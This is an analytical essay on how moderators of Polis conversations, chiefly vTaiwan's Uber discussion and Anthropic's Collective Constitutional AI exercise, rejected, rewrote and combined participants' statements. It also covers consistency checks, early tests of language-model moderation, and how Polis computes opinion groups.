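The Uber record contains harsh criticism but nothing plainly hate speech. One participant wrote that allowing Uber showed how "incapable" and "untrustworthy" the government was. The moderator rejected this long statement and 12 minutes later entered a shorter one that called the transport ministry incapable. The moderator evidently did not object to harsh words about the government.

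### Unclear statements

The moderators of Collective Constitutional AI rejected statements that were "too badly phrased to be understood", but accepted ungrammatical ones that were easy to understand, such as "AI should not rule human" and "So should always present all side of a situation".

One participant in the Uber conversation wrote that "it is fine" but would be better if it were open to the public, and fifteen minutes later submitted "I think so and it needs to be justified". Both may be answers to vTaiwan's prompt, which ended in a question, but a voter can't tell what "it" refers to. The moderator rejected both and apparently did not try to reword them, which was sensible because any clear version would have been a guess at what the participant meant.

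Polis now tries to prevent such statements with advice next to the box where people write. Gelauff reproduces a recent version, in which Polis asks for "a stand-alone idea" in clear and concise wording and tells participants twice that they are not replying to anyone.

Statements that seem clear to every reader but mean different things to different readers are harder to spot. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this ambiguity. A varied set of readers is asked whether a rule permits or prohibits each of several concrete cases. An answer counts as 1 if the reader thinks the rule permits the case, 0 if it prohibits the case, and one half if the reader can't say which. If the average answer is *x*, the disagreement score for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The rule's ambiguity is the average of these scores over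 the cases.

Suppose a statement says that AI should not give medical advice, and the case is a chatbot explaining what a drug does. The score is 1, the maximum, if half the readers think the statement permits this, and 0.36 if 90% do.

A high score can occur because individual readers are unsure what a statement means, or because they are confident of different meanings. Polis can detect only the first problem, since unsure readers may pass. Readers who are confident of different meanings will all vote, and the total will combine their votes on different proposals.

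Dong and colleagues applied their measure to two large public discussions, including the one on Uber, and did not find that vaguer statements attracted broader support. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. They had expected vague statements to attract broader support because people can agree on a vague rule and postpone arguing about how to apply it. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* also suggests that abstract statements can help people find common ground.

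This suggests that clarifying vague statements does not reduce consensus, which mildly supports the practice, but the evidence is limited. For the Uber data, a language model wrote the 60 cases and simulated the 30 readers, and the researchers compared simulated readers with real people on only one subject, university rules on speech. The Uber moderator had also removed or rewritten many unclear statements, so the ones with enough votes to study were probably clearer than what participants submitted.

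### Why two ideas spoil a vote

The Computational Democracy Project illustrates the rule against multiple ideas with a statement on opioids. The statement combines two proposals: that society should treat opioids as a health emergency instead of using the criminal justice system, and that doctors who overprescribe, rather than addicts, should go to prison. A vote to agree does not show which proposal the voter supports.

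Suppose 60% of participants support the first idea in a combined statement and 60% support the second. Between 20% and 60% support both, depending on how far the two groups overlap. People who support only one idea might agree, disagree or pass. If none of them agree, the combined statement gets 20% to 60% agreement. If they all agree because they like half of it, it gets 60% to 100%. The same levels of support for the two ideas could therefore produce any result from 20% to 100%, whereas two separate statements would have shown 60% for each.

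Combining two ideas in one statement can also keep both from qualifying. In Collective Constitutional AI, a statement needed a group-aware consensus of about 0.723 to qualify. An idea that 90% of each of the two opinion groups supported would score 0.9², or 0.81. But if a statement combined two such ideas and only people who liked both agreed, its support in each group could be as low as 80%, which would lower its score to 0.64.

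The Project's remedy is to reject a multi-part statement, copy it, divide it and enter the parts as seed statements, which has to happen before people vote on it. Huang and colleagues divided the accepted statements into single ideas when counting towards their target of 95, but they couldn't divide the votes. For example, "The AI should be kind, honest, and helpful" contains three ideas but has only one set of votes.

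Dividing a statement takes more judgement than the guidance suggests. The second sentence about opioids makes two claims, that the doctors should go to prison and that addicts should not, so a strict moderator would enter three seeds. The call to imprison doctors is also in tension with the wish to avoid using criminal justice, and a voter might want to object to the combination itself.

Some statements with two clauses express a single idea because one clause is a condition of the other. In the Uber conversation, a participant wrote, as part of a longer statement, that either Uber or taxis would be fine as long as drivers had a licence and insured their passengers. If a moderator split this into one statement that Uber is fine and another that drivers must insure their passengers, voters could agree with both but couldn't express that they accepted Uber only on the condition of insurance.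 The moderator rejected the whole statement, probably because it also made other points.

Splitting a statement also changes its author, because the parts enter Polis under the organiser's number. The participant's automatic "agree" stays with the rejected original, so the participant has to come across the parts and vote again to support them.

### How the Uber moderator divided and combined statements

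On the second day of voting, a participant made four points in one statement: Uber should not exist, its charges were unreasonable, it managed cars and drivers badly, and its drivers had no professional training. The moderator rejected the statement and within about six minutes entered two others, one that Uber drivers should obtain an occupational driving licence and one that Uber did not strictly check the quality of its drivers.

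If these statements were meant to replace the original, they left out two of its points, the demand that Uber should not exist and the complaint about charges. The moderator may have dropped the first because a statement about suspending the company was already in circulation, but no other statement covered the charges. The point about training also became a more specific demand for a licence. Someone could think that Uber drivers need better training without thinking that they need the same licence as taxi drivers.

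In another case, the moderator kept half of a statement and made it more pointed. A participant had written that Uber should keep passengers safe and that the government should treat all transport providers equally. Almost two hours later, the moderator entered a statement calling for fair regulation of all providers "rather than protect specific ones". That phrase implies that the government was protecting some providers, which the participant had not said.

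The moderator also seems to have combined ideas that a participant had kept apart. In just over two minutes, participant 1052 submitted three statements: that Uber needed suitable insurance, that its cars need not be any particular colour, and that because Uber charged an administration fee, it had to ensure the quality of its drivers and service. The moderator rejected all three. More than three hours later, the moderator entered a statement that because Uber charged an administration fee, it had to insure its passengers. This attached the reason from the third statement to the demand from the first. A voter who wanted insurance but thought the fee irrelevant could no longer say so clearly.

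### Rewriting in Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues report that they rewrote statements "wherever possible" instead of deleting them. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

This rewrite is nearly harmless. The original answered a request for chatbot rules, so it was clear that the chatbot was the one that should never harass people. The new version makes sense without that context and matches the form of the other statements. The only substantive addition is "users", which slightly narrows the rule. A chatbot could also write a sexually abusive message about someone who isn't using it, which the original wording arguably covers.

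The larger change came after the vote. As a training principle, the statement became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which makes the rule depend on how users see the response. A user who asks for a lewd message to send to a colleague may not see it as harassment, but the colleague probably would. The model would not necessarily write the message, because other principles discourage abusive responses.

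The published accounts do not give the number of statements the moderators rewrote, so one example is not enough to judge how careful they usually were. According to these accounts, the team tried to avoid "editorialization" and to change wording as little as possible when turning statements into principles.

### Originals and replacements in the Uber record

The Uber record shows rewriting more clearly because it contains both the rejected statements and the moderator's own. The table shows five rejected statements and their apparent replacements, all shortened. "Narrowed" means that the replacement keeps the proposal but limits it to fewer cases. "Changed" means that the replacement makes a different claim, so someone could reasonably agree with one statement and disagree with the other. A replacement that was merely "clarified" would give a reasonable voter no reason to vote differently.

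| Participant's statement | Moderator's statement | Time between them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23: The government should control the individual profiles of all drivers | 24: The government should control the individual profiles of all Uber drivers | 24 minutes | Clarified if the author meant only Uber drivers; otherwise narrowed |
| 45: Uber should consider carpooling | 46: Uber should consider carpooling, with passengers still paying | 2 minutes | Narrowed |
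| 47: Uber claims to benefit everyone but only wants to profit from loopholes | 48: Uber's business model cannot afford tax and insurance | 5 minutes | Changed |
| 82: Taxi drivers will find a way to survive, as they did by joining occupational associations | 84: It is good that Uber challenges the tradition of taxi drivers having to join these associations | 7 minutes | Changed |
| 95: Uber penalises drivers with low ratings, but bad taxi drivers keep working, so I feel safe with Uber and avoid taxis | 96: Customers, not just the government, should be able to rate taxis | 4 minutes | Changed |

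These classifications are tentative because the texts are English translations by one of the researchers behind *Sorting a Public*, and a difference in English may be smaller or larger in Chinese. For example, the moderator rejected a participant's statement that Uber was cheaper than a taxi and later entered one that is practically identical in translation. The moderator presumably changed something that the translation doesn't show.

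The pairings are also inferences from the subject, order and timing of the statements. According to the Computational Democracy Project's export guide, each statement has its own number and its author's number, but no field links a replacement to its original. The replacements all have author number 0, the moderator's number. *Sorting a Public* treats statement 24 as a probable rewrite of statement 23. The other four pairs are based on how similar the statements are and on their being submitted within minutes of each other. Some of the moderator's statements may have been new ideas prompted by what participants wrote.

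The first pair shows how hard it is to tell what an author meant. Twenty-eight seconds before submitting statement 23, its author had written that every Uber driver should insure passengers. This suggests that the participant was thinking about Uber, in which case the moderator only made the meaning explicit. But the participant had just used the term "Uber driver", so "all drivers" may have been deliberate. The difference matters because someone could want the same controls on everyone who drives passengers but object to singling out Uber.

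In the carpooling pair, the moderator may have wanted to rule out free lifts, which would raise different questions of law and cost. If so, the replacement is easier to interpret. But it adds a second idea to a statement that had only one. A voter who favours carpooling and has no view on payment has to decide how to treat the extra clause.

Statement 47 accuses Uber of bad motives, while 48 says that its business couldn't cover its costs under ordinary rules. Neither claim gives much support to the other, since a company that profits from loopholes might still be able to pay its taxes. The moderator may have been trying to replace an attack on the company with a claim that people could discuss calmly, but the rewrite removed the accusation as well as its tone.

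The fourth pair changed the most. The participant predicted that taxi drivers would adapt, as they had before. A taxi driver could have written this with pride, without meaning to praise Uber. The replacement praises Uber for challenging a tradition. If the participant disliked the company, the moderator turned their remark into support for the other side.

Statement 96 is also a new claim, but arguably a more useful one. The original compares two services and explains one person's choice between them. The replacement is a proposal that the authorities or taxi companies could carry out, and people who never use Uber can vote on it. Six days later, another participant suggested that customers rate taxi drivers and that drivers with low ratings could lose their contracts. The moderator rejected this, perhaps as a duplicate of 96 or because it made several points. The moderator's version therefore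 stayed in the conversation without the participant's proposed consequence for bad drivers.

The five pairs are not typical of all the rewriting. *Sorting a Public* also identifies a case in which a participant complained at length that Uber's fees made no sense because its premium service was sometimes cheaper than UberX. Less than three minutes later, the moderator entered a shorter statement that the logic behind the fees seemed opaque and that the premium service was sometimes cheaper. The replacement omits the participant's explanation of how Uber set its fees but keeps the complaint and the example. Most people would probably vote the same way on both statements.

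### The case for rewriting

Rewriting gives people who write badly a better chance of being heard. Polis asks participants to put an opinion into one short, self-contained sentence, which is easier for people who write for a living. Someone who types a muddled paragraph on a phone may have noticed a problem that nobody else has. A moderator who can only accept or reject that paragraph must either waste other people's votes on it or lose the idea.

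The 140-character limit does less to keep statements simple in Chinese, where 140 characters can hold several sentences. The English translation of one rejected Uber statement is more than 500 characters long and contains questions about tax, driving tests, car registration and insurance, so a single vote on it would have meant little.

Rewriting can also improve the opinion groups. *Sorting a Public* suggests that the moderator clarified statements so that votes would make sense, since confused votes would make it harder for the algorithm to place people in groups. This is plausible, but the record contains no test of it. Several of the rejected originals received almost no votes, so there is little to compare with the votes on their replacements.

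Rewriting statements takes considerable work, because a moderator has to reject the original and enter the new text separately. The facilitator who favours strong moderation in national conversations has asked for a way to edit statements directly. That would save time, but unless Polis kept the earlier text, it would also remove the evidence needed to check the Uber moderator's changes.

### Whose opinion the votes measure

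Votes on a replacement statement are evidence of what people think about it, but they become misleading when organisers present the statement as something the public proposed. If 90% of voters agree that customers should rate taxis, organisers can fairly report that the idea is popular, but not that a participant suggested it in statement 95.

The appendix to *Sorting a Public* lists 145 statements from the Uber conversation, including 61 accepted ones submitted from the second day of voting onwards. The moderator wrote 27 of those 61, or 44%. Nearly all of the 27 follow a rejected statement on a similar subject, so they look like attempts to preserve participants' ideas. But the moderator could also have introduced their own opinions this way, and it is hard to tell the difference from the record.

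*Sorting a Public* observes that moderators have to judge what is important in a statement and what its author "meant". A moderator with a strong opinion on the subject may misread people without noticing. The Uber replacements do not consistently favour one side, since statement 48 criticises the company and statement 84 praises it. This is some evidence that the moderator was not deliberately favouring a side, but even a fair moderator can misunderstand statements.

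The objection is strongest when the original was clear. Statement 45 was short and made one proposal, so voters could have judged it as it stood. The objection is weaker for the long statements, because without a rewrite, often nobody would have voted on any part of them. A moderator can apply the same test as for duplicates, which is whether a reasonable person might vote differently on the two versions. If so, the new version is a different statement, and the moderator should also let voters see the original if it is intelligible, since this would take few extra votes.

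### Asking the author

Moderators can't easily ask authors to approve new wording, because Polis statements are usually anonymous and authors get no notice of moderation decisions. The export gives each author a number, but moderators can't use it to contact them. Waiting for authors to return wouldn't work well either. Gelauff notes that participants can leave at any time, and many may never come back.

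It is more practical to get a participant's approval for a rewording while they are still writing. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) suggests that tools using language models could propose a different wording or ask for more context. Only the participants knew what they meant, so such a tool could have asked the participant who wrote statement 23 whether "all drivers" included taxi drivers, and the participant who wrote "I think so" what the statement referred to.

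*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI to help people express positions they struggle to put into words, as long as it does not reach conclusions on their behalf. A rewording tool could easily violate that condition, because people may accept a fluent suggestion without noticing that it changes their meaning. The fourth Uber pair shows how much the meaning of a short sentence can change. Such a tool should therefore submit the original unless the participant actively chooses the new version.

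These are proposals for what software could do. Polis does not appear to have a feature that asks authors to approve a rewording, and none of the organisers of the AI deliberations describes using a separate tool to do this.

The Collective Constitutional AI exercise could have avoided some rewriting by giving participants a template. Huang and colleagues suggest that templates or more specific questions might produce more precise principles in future. If the text box had already contained the words "The AI should", the participant who wrote "Never sexually harass" would probably have produced an acceptable statement without help. But a template can't stop people from adding a second idea, and it makes some opinions harder to express, such as a view on what the company should do.

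Participants can also rewrite statements themselves. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* advises people to pass on a statement that mixes good and bad points, then write a version they can fully support or oppose, or break it into simpler statements. The new wording then comes from someone who holds the opinion, though not necessarily the original author. But this requires the moderator to let the flawed statement through, and most participants never write anything. In Collective Constitutional AI, they would also have had to cast up to 30 votes before they could correct it.

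Until authors can approve changes, organisers can at least publish a list that pairs each replacement with the number of the original. The moderator already knows which statement prompted the new one and would only need to write down two numbers. With such a list, readers of the Uber results could have checked the pairs in the table instead of inferring them from timestamps.

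## Moderator discretion and inconsistent enforcement

Publishing each rewritten statement next to its original would let readers check a moderator's changes. Checking whether the moderator applied the rules evenly is harder because readers would have to compare decisions with one another.

### Who made the decisions

In the interview on archive.tw, Audrey Tang said that every vTaiwan conversation before 2018 had a single moderator, because the software allowed only one. That person had to remember perhaps a hundred different statements and notice when a new one repeated any of them. Tang found this easier than facilitating a meeting, because a facilitator must also guess which camp will agree with each new point, while Polis determines this by counting votes. In 2018, vTaiwan created a group account that several people could share.

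Huang and colleagues' announcement of Collective Constitutional AI says the Collective Intelligence Project moderated "unilaterally". The later paper differs slightly, crediting two people from the Project, Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, with running the stage that included moderation, "with input from" Liane Lovitt of Anthropic. It doesn't say whether Lovitt commented on individual statements, or whether Huang and Siddarth each read every statement or divided them up.

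Two or three people worked independently when the team later split and merged statements, but Huang and colleagues report no second reading of the rejections. The merging probably affected a little over 100 statements, and the team rejected about 850.

The difference has a practical reason. Moderators had to decide quickly because participants were waiting for statements to vote on, whereas the merging could wait until voting was over. But a second person could have read a sample of the rejections at the end of each day.

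### What rejection rates can show

*Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) gives totals for two sets of Polis data. One is a conversation about local life in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The other combines four New Zealand conversations on biodiversity, fresh water, taxes and affordable housing. The table compares them with the two cases covered most closely here.

| Conversation | Statements | Rejected | Share rejected |
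|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling Green | 896 | 289 | 32% |
| New Zealand, four topics | 752 | 294 | 39% |
| Uber, participants' statements in the published list | 99 | 63 | 64% |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,127 | about 852 | 76% |

Across the 112 conversations whose decisions Gelauff tabulates, moderators rejected 45% of participants' statements. Collective Constitutional AI's rejection rate was well above that, but this doesn't show that its moderators were unusually biased, or even unusually strict.

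The figure of 852 may include statements that the team later removed. The announcement says that the researchers processed the raw data to remove "invalid participants and comments", but gives no separate count. The paper's picture of the opinion groups shows 1,094 people, while the final sample had 1,002, so the team seems to have dropped about 90 people after the vote, perhaps along with any statements they had written.

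Rewriting also raises the rate, because the original counts as rejected even when its idea survives in a new version.

The rejection rate also depends on the size of the conversation, because duplicates become more common as more people write. Suppose participants have 300 different ideas, all equally likely to come up, and a moderator rejects every duplicate and nothing else. Of the first 300 statements, about 190 would be new, so the moderator would reject 37%. Of 1,127 statements, about 293 would be new, so the moderator would reject 74% under the same rule. Real ideas are not equally popular, but the example shows that a 76% rejection rate could come mostly from duplicates.

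A low rejection rate doesn't prove fairness either, since a moderator who rejects only 5% of statements could take them all from one side. To check for bias, a researcher could use the export to work out which opinion group each statement's author belonged to, then compare the groups' rejection rates. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison for their exercise, but they have published the data for it.

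Even a gap between the groups would need explaining. One group might repeat itself more, or write longer statements.

### A tally of the Uber record

The appendix to *Sorting a Public* allows a rough version of this comparison. It lists the first 145 of the 196 statements in the Uber conversation, with each author's number and the moderator's decision. It does not give the authors' opinion groups, so the tally below sorts the statements by content.

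A statement counts as favourable if it praises Uber or similar services, criticises taxis, or asks for lighter rules. It counts as critical if it criticises Uber, or asks the government to stop the company or impose duties such as tax, insurance or licensing. Statements that do both, do neither, or apply equally to all drivers go in a third category.

| Author | Stance | Accepted | Rejected | Share rejected |
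|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Favourable | 20 | 27 | 57% |
| Participants | Critical | 5 | 22 | 81% |
| Participants | Neither or mixed | 11 | 14 | 56% |
| Moderator | Favourable | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderator | Critical | 26 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderator | Neither or mixed | 11 | 2 | 15% |

The moderator rejected participants' statements that criticised Uber far more often than favourable ones. Some statements are hard to classify, but that doesn't explain the gap, since counting six borderline statements as critical only lowers the share of critical statements rejected from 81% to 76%. Chance is harder to rule out because, with so few statements, a gap this wide would arise by luck about one time in twenty.

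If moderation shifted the balance of the pool, it did so against Uber. Participants submitted many more favourable statements than critical ones, but after the moderator's own statements were added, voters could see 31 critical statements and 27 favourable ones. The participants' rows look like bias in favour of Uber only when read without the moderator's rows.

The moderator's early statements also offer an innocent explanation for many of the rejections. Eleven critical ones, on matters such as tax and insurance, were already in circulation before the second day of voting, so a new statement asking Uber to insure its passengers was likely to repeat an earlier one, unlike a statement praising Uber's cars. Several of the early critics also wrote at length, which gave the moderator another reason to reject their statements.

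The main loss for Uber's critics was their own wording. The moderator wrote 26 of the 31 critical statements that voters could see (84%), but only 7 of the 27 favourable ones (26%). Critics therefore voted mostly on the moderator's account of their position, which can differ from the original, as the replacements show.

### Similar statements with different outcomes

Totals cannot show whether a moderator broke a rule. That takes pairs of statements that the same rule should treat alike.

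The moderator was right to accept only one of the two identical "winwin" statements, so a difference in outcome does not by itself show inconsistent enforcement. By contrast, the moderator accepted both statement 0, the moderator's seed "I have used Uber app/service", and statement 43, a participant's "I have used Uber service", submitted 18 days later. The rule against duplicates should have excluded the second, unless the Chinese texts differ in a way that the translation hides.

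The table lists some other cases. In each row, the same rule seems to apply to both sides.

| Rule | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One opinion per statement | 110: either service is fine with a licence and insurance; customers should choose; quality attracts people | 121: Uber is better; taxi drivers are impolite; Uber should stay as it is |
| One opinion per statement | 113: carpooling is good; no public money for taxi drivers; let the market decide | 119, by the moderator: taxi fares should not rise; let Uber compete; let the market decide |
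| No questions | 25, 26, 27, 36, 93 and 110 | 140, which asks why the government regulates unlicensed taxis |
| No duplicates | 22: Uber drivers should insure passengers, like seed 16 | 141: Uber must pay tax in Taiwan, like seed 8 |

Length is the most obvious reason for rejecting statements 110 and 113, but the moderator accepted others that were just as long. In translation, statement 113 has 34 words. Among the accepted statements, statement 122, which asks for Uber drivers to pass the same tests as taxi drivers, has 50, and statement 123, on whether Uber needs new regulations, has 62.

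The number of opinions in a statement arguably matters more than the number of words, which would be a reasonable basis for treating statements 123 and 113 differently. Statement 123 takes one position, that new rules are worthwhile only if the public thinks Uber has a large influence, and the rest explains it. Statement 113 makes three separate proposals. This distinction doesn't explain the treatment of statement 121, which also makes three points.

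Submission dates explain more of the inconsistency. In the published list, the moderator rejected 52 of the 74 statements that participants submitted before 28 July (70%), but only 11 of the 25 submitted from then on (44%). The last of the moderator's own statements is dated 27 July. Every rejected statement in the table was submitted before 28 July, while statements 121, 122, 123, 140 and 141 were submitted on or after that date.

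The likely cause is a rush of visitors. Polis numbers people in the order they take part. Someone who submitted a statement late on 28 July is number 1324, and someone who submitted one 14 hours later is number 2354, so about a thousand people seem to have arrived in between. One moderator could hardly have kept rewriting everything at that pace, and may have decided to let rougher statements through. This would be a sensible response to the workload, but people who wrote in the first two weeks faced a stricter standard than people who wrote later.

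The higher rejection rate for critical statements comes entirely from the period before 28 July, when the moderator rejected 21 of the 23 critical statements (91%) and 19 of the 33 favourable ones (58%). Afterwards the gap reversed, with the moderator rejecting 1 of 4 critical statements and 8 of 14 favourable ones. The later numbers are small, but they don't suggest a lasting preference for one side.

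Statement 119 is the hardest to defend. The moderator entered it about five hours after a participant submitted statement 113, which makes some of the same points. Statement 119 apparently replaced statement 113, but it is longer and contains just as many opinions. The rule of one opinion per statement was meant to make votes easier to interpret, and that reason applies equally to statements the moderator writes.

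### Uneven decisions in Collective Constitutional AI

The published accounts of the AI exercise quote only a few rejected statements, so outsiders can check its moderation less thoroughly. The accepted statements still show how the moderators applied some of the criteria.

The clearest lapses were with duplicates. The moderators said they rejected them, but "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased" both passed moderation, as did "AI should never control humans" and "AI should not rule human". It is hard to imagine anyone voting differently on the two statements about bias, though a reasonable person could do so on "honest" and "not lie". Some participants presumably had statements rejected for repeating an idea that others were allowed to repeat.

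These lapses are understandable, because a moderator reading the thousandth statement had to remember several hundred others, and one duplicate in the pool did little harm. The team also caught both pairs later, when it merged similar statements.

The rule against statements on product capabilities is more puzzling, because the public constitution includes one principle favouring the response that is "as smart as possible" and another favouring the one that is "more convenient". Intelligence is clearly a capability. Moderators also accepted a request for "an option" to ask for clarification, which sounds like a product feature.

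The moderators may instead have judged statements by whether they could help a model choose between two answers. These principles pass that test, because one answer can be smarter or more convenient than another. But one answer can also be more up to date, and the moderators rejected both of the quoted statements about being up to date. The principle about being smart also does not seem to have made the model more capable. The model trained on the public constitution scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, and the one trained on Anthropic's own list scored 72.4%.

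The feasibility rule has a similar problem. The moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do it. They accepted "AI should have emotion", though choosing between written answers can at most make a model write as if it had feelings. They may reasonably have read that statement as a wish about the chatbot's manner. But they could have read the rejected statement just as generously, as a wish that the chatbot encourage people to report crimes.

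All the criteria leave room for judgement, as Huang and colleagues concede, so it would go too far to say that the moderators decided at random. A decision is inconsistent only if the moderators could not give a reason for it that also fits their other decisions. The decisions on the two statements about bias meet that description, but the others might not if the moderators had a narrower rule than the one they published.

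Participants can still vote against a statement that moderators wrongly accept, as they did with the one about emotion, but a wrongly rejected statement is left out of the results, and none of the exercise's later checks would have restored it.

### An early test of automated moderation

Software could in principle apply a rule the same way throughout a conversation. Bhatia and Sukthankar tested this by giving a language model five sets of Polis statements, one from Bowling Green and one for each of the four New Zealand topics, and comparing its decisions with those of the human moderators. They used Mixtral, which Mistral released in 2023. It is far weaker than current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

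The researchers wrote instructions based on the Computational Democracy Project's guidelines and showed the model one statement at a time. In the simplest version, the model labeled each statement "accept", "reject" or "unsure". Other versions offered seven labels, asked the model to write a thought before deciding, or had it first identify the problem, the solution and the number of ideas in the statement. Combining these options gave eight versions.

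They scored each version with a measure called F1, which combines two questions: how many of the moderators' rejections the model found, and how many of the model's rejections the moderators shared. The formula is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of statements that both rejected, *FP* the number that only the model rejected, and *FN* the number that only the moderators rejected. A perfect match scores 1. The simplest version did best, with an average of 0.24. Its false positive rate, the share of the statements accepted by moderators that the model rejected, averaged 0.06.

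For Bowling Green, the model's F1 was 0.26 and its false positive rate was again 0.06. It wrongly rejected about 36 (0.06 × 607) of the 607 statements that moderators had accepted. Moderators had rejected 289 statements, which is the sum of *TP* and *FN*, so the F1 formula gives 0.26 = 2*TP* / (*TP* + 289 + 36), and *TP* is about 49. The model therefore found roughly one in six of the statements that moderators had rejected, and more than a third of the statements it rejected were ones they had accepted.

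Picking 85 statements at random would have found about 27 of the rejections, so the model did better than chance. But rejecting every statement would have given an F1 of 0.49, nearly twice the model's score. Bhatia and Sukthankar present the low false positive rate as the model's main strength, but it was low largely because the model seldom rejected anything.

Their explanation of which error they prefer is inconsistent. They argue, sensibly, that wrongly rejecting a statement does more harm than wrongly accepting one, but conclude that "we prefer false positives to false negatives". In their scoring, a false positive is a wrongly rejected statement, the error they want to avoid. They try to keep false positives low elsewhere in the paper, so they probably swapped the two terms in this sentence.

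The design made a low score almost inevitable, because a model that sees one statement at a time cannot detect duplicates, and Tang described moderation as mostly a matter of removing them. None of the seven labels was for duplicates either, although the guidelines list them as a ground for rejection. Bhatia and Sukthankar acknowledge the problem and suggest first using software to group statements with similar meanings, since showing the model all the statements would have exceeded its memory.

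That limit has largely gone. At a maximum of 140 characters each, all 1,127 statements from Collective Constitutional AI would total fewer than 160,000 characters, which current models can process at once. But no published study seems to have repeated the comparison on Polis data with a newer model, and people still removed statements by hand in the more recent Polis 2.0 study of American opinion on AI. It is therefore unclear how well a current model would do, though it should be much better at finding duplicates.

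A higher score would not settle whether to use a model for moderation, because the test treats the human decisions as correct, and the Uber record suggests that they are not always consistent. The test would mark a model down for correctly rejecting statement 43 as a duplicate of statement 0, and would reward it for being strict before 28 July and lenient afterwards.

A language model may also make inconsistent decisions. Bhatia and Sukthankar cite a study of moderation on Reddit in which an older model sometimes reversed its decision when asked again. They also warn that models may pick up biases from their training data. One moderator's bias affects the conversations that person runs, but if many organisers used the same model, its bias would affect all their conversations in the same direction, and comparing those conversations would not reveal it.

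It would be safer to have a model look for inconsistencies and leave the decisions to people. Before a moderator rejects a statement, the model could show them the most similar accepted statements, or it could list similar statements with opposite outcomes at the end of each day. Someone would still have to decide whether the difference was justified.

### Second moderators

The Computational Democracy Project recommends a written rubric partly for consistency. Collective Constitutional AI had one, but its moderators still accepted the two statements about bias. Even when a rubric requires moderators to reject duplicates, they have to judge how similar two statements must be to count as duplicates.

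Adding moderators may not make enforcement more consistent. If several people share an account and divide the queue, each statement still gets only one reading, and the outcome now depends on who reads it. To check the decisions, two people have to read the same statements, and the second should not know what the first decided.

Reading every statement twice takes a long time, but a sample is often enough. If a second moderator reread 100 of the 852 rejections, chosen at random, and would have accepted 10 of them, the best estimate would be that about 85 of all the rejections are doubtful, with a plausible range from about 50 to 150. At half a minute per statement, rereading the sample would take less than an hour.

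Organisers who reread a sample of all statements, accepted and rejected, should be careful about reporting simple agreement, which can make moderators look more consistent than they are. If two moderators each rejected 76% of statements at random, without reading them, they would still agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64). Agreement of 85% is therefore only a little under 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a measure statisticians call Cohen's kappa.

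A second moderator from the same organisation may share the first's blind spots and agree with decisions that participants would find strange. In the Uber conversation, a supporter and a critic of the company could each have read a sample of the rejections. They would have been well placed to notice when a replacement missed the point of the original.

### Reasons, notice and appeal

Recording a reason for each rejection would take very little effort. A moderator could choose from a short list, such as spam, duplicate, off-topic, abusive or containing several ideas. For a duplicate, the moderator could also give the number of the statement it repeats. Devine and colleagues' moderators logged every decision in their project on AI governance, so this is feasible in practice.

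Recording reasons would make the other checks much more useful. If the Uber moderator had marked statement 113 as "several ideas", readers could ask why statement 119 was acceptable. Without a reason, they first have to guess which rule the moderator applied. Requiring moderators to name the earlier statement would also make them look for it, which might prevent some mistakes.

*Polis Discussion* also lists transparent moderation as something Polis needs. The facilitator who argues for strong moderation in national conversations has wondered whether participants should be able to see everything others submitted, along with the moderation decisions and the reasons for them. But the facilitator did not consider this a priority, because no participant had ever asked what happened to their statement.

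A lack of questions from participants about rejected statements is weak evidence that they don't care. Polis never notifies them of a rejection, and most leave after a few minutes, so few would have known there was anything to ask about.

Notifying participants whose statements were rejected need not be difficult. In the archive.tw interview, Tang mentioned that Polis already sent reminders to participants who left an email address. A similar message could give the decision and the reason, though it would not reach people who left no address. Organisers who worry about provoking arguments with people who submitted spam could send it only for statements rejected on other grounds.

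The case for a formal appeal is weaker. Appeals mostly help persistent, confident people, who are probably not the ones whose statements a moderator is most likely to misunderstand. A campaign could also take up the moderators' time by appealing every rejection. A random second reading treats all authors alike and doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

An appeal can still reveal something a second moderator would miss, because only the author knows what the statement meant. The participant who wrote about taxi drivers finding a way to survive could have explained that the statement was not a compliment to Uber. For this to work, someone other than the original moderator should hear the appeal, but the Crowd Wisdom Project's policy does not guarantee that.

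Corrections also have to come quickly, because a statement collects no votes while voters can't see it. In the Uber conversation, a correction on the second day would have left about four weeks for voting on the statement. In a conversation that receives a quarter of its responses in the first 24 hours, a reply that takes three days will often come too late to make much difference.

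## How rejections change opinion groups and consensus scores

A rejection can change the results for statements that the moderators accepted. Polis forms its opinion groups from the votes on all the accepted statements, then scores each statement by how those groups voted on it. Rejecting one statement can therefore move people between groups, which can raise or lower the score of a statement on a different subject.

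### From votes to opinion groups

Small and colleagues describe the calculation as of 2021. Polis starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of that statement's votes. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on about 38 of the 275 accepted statements, so averages would fill about 86% of the table. With all 1,127 statements in the pool, averages would have filled about 97%.

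The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarise a table with many columns. PCA finds the combination of statements along which participants differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences. These become the axes of the opinion map. A statement on which everyone votes alike does not affect the axes, while statements that divide participants in the same way add to each other's influence.

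Filling an empty cell with an average adds no information about the participant, so people who cast few votes land near the centre of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. This doubles the distance for someone who voted on a quarter of the statements.

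Polis then divides the people on the map into groups using k-means. It starts with a provisional centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The aim is to minimise the within-group sum of squares, which is the total of all participants' squared distances from the centres of their groups. To save computing time, Polis first makes up to 100 small clusters and then combines them into opinion groups.

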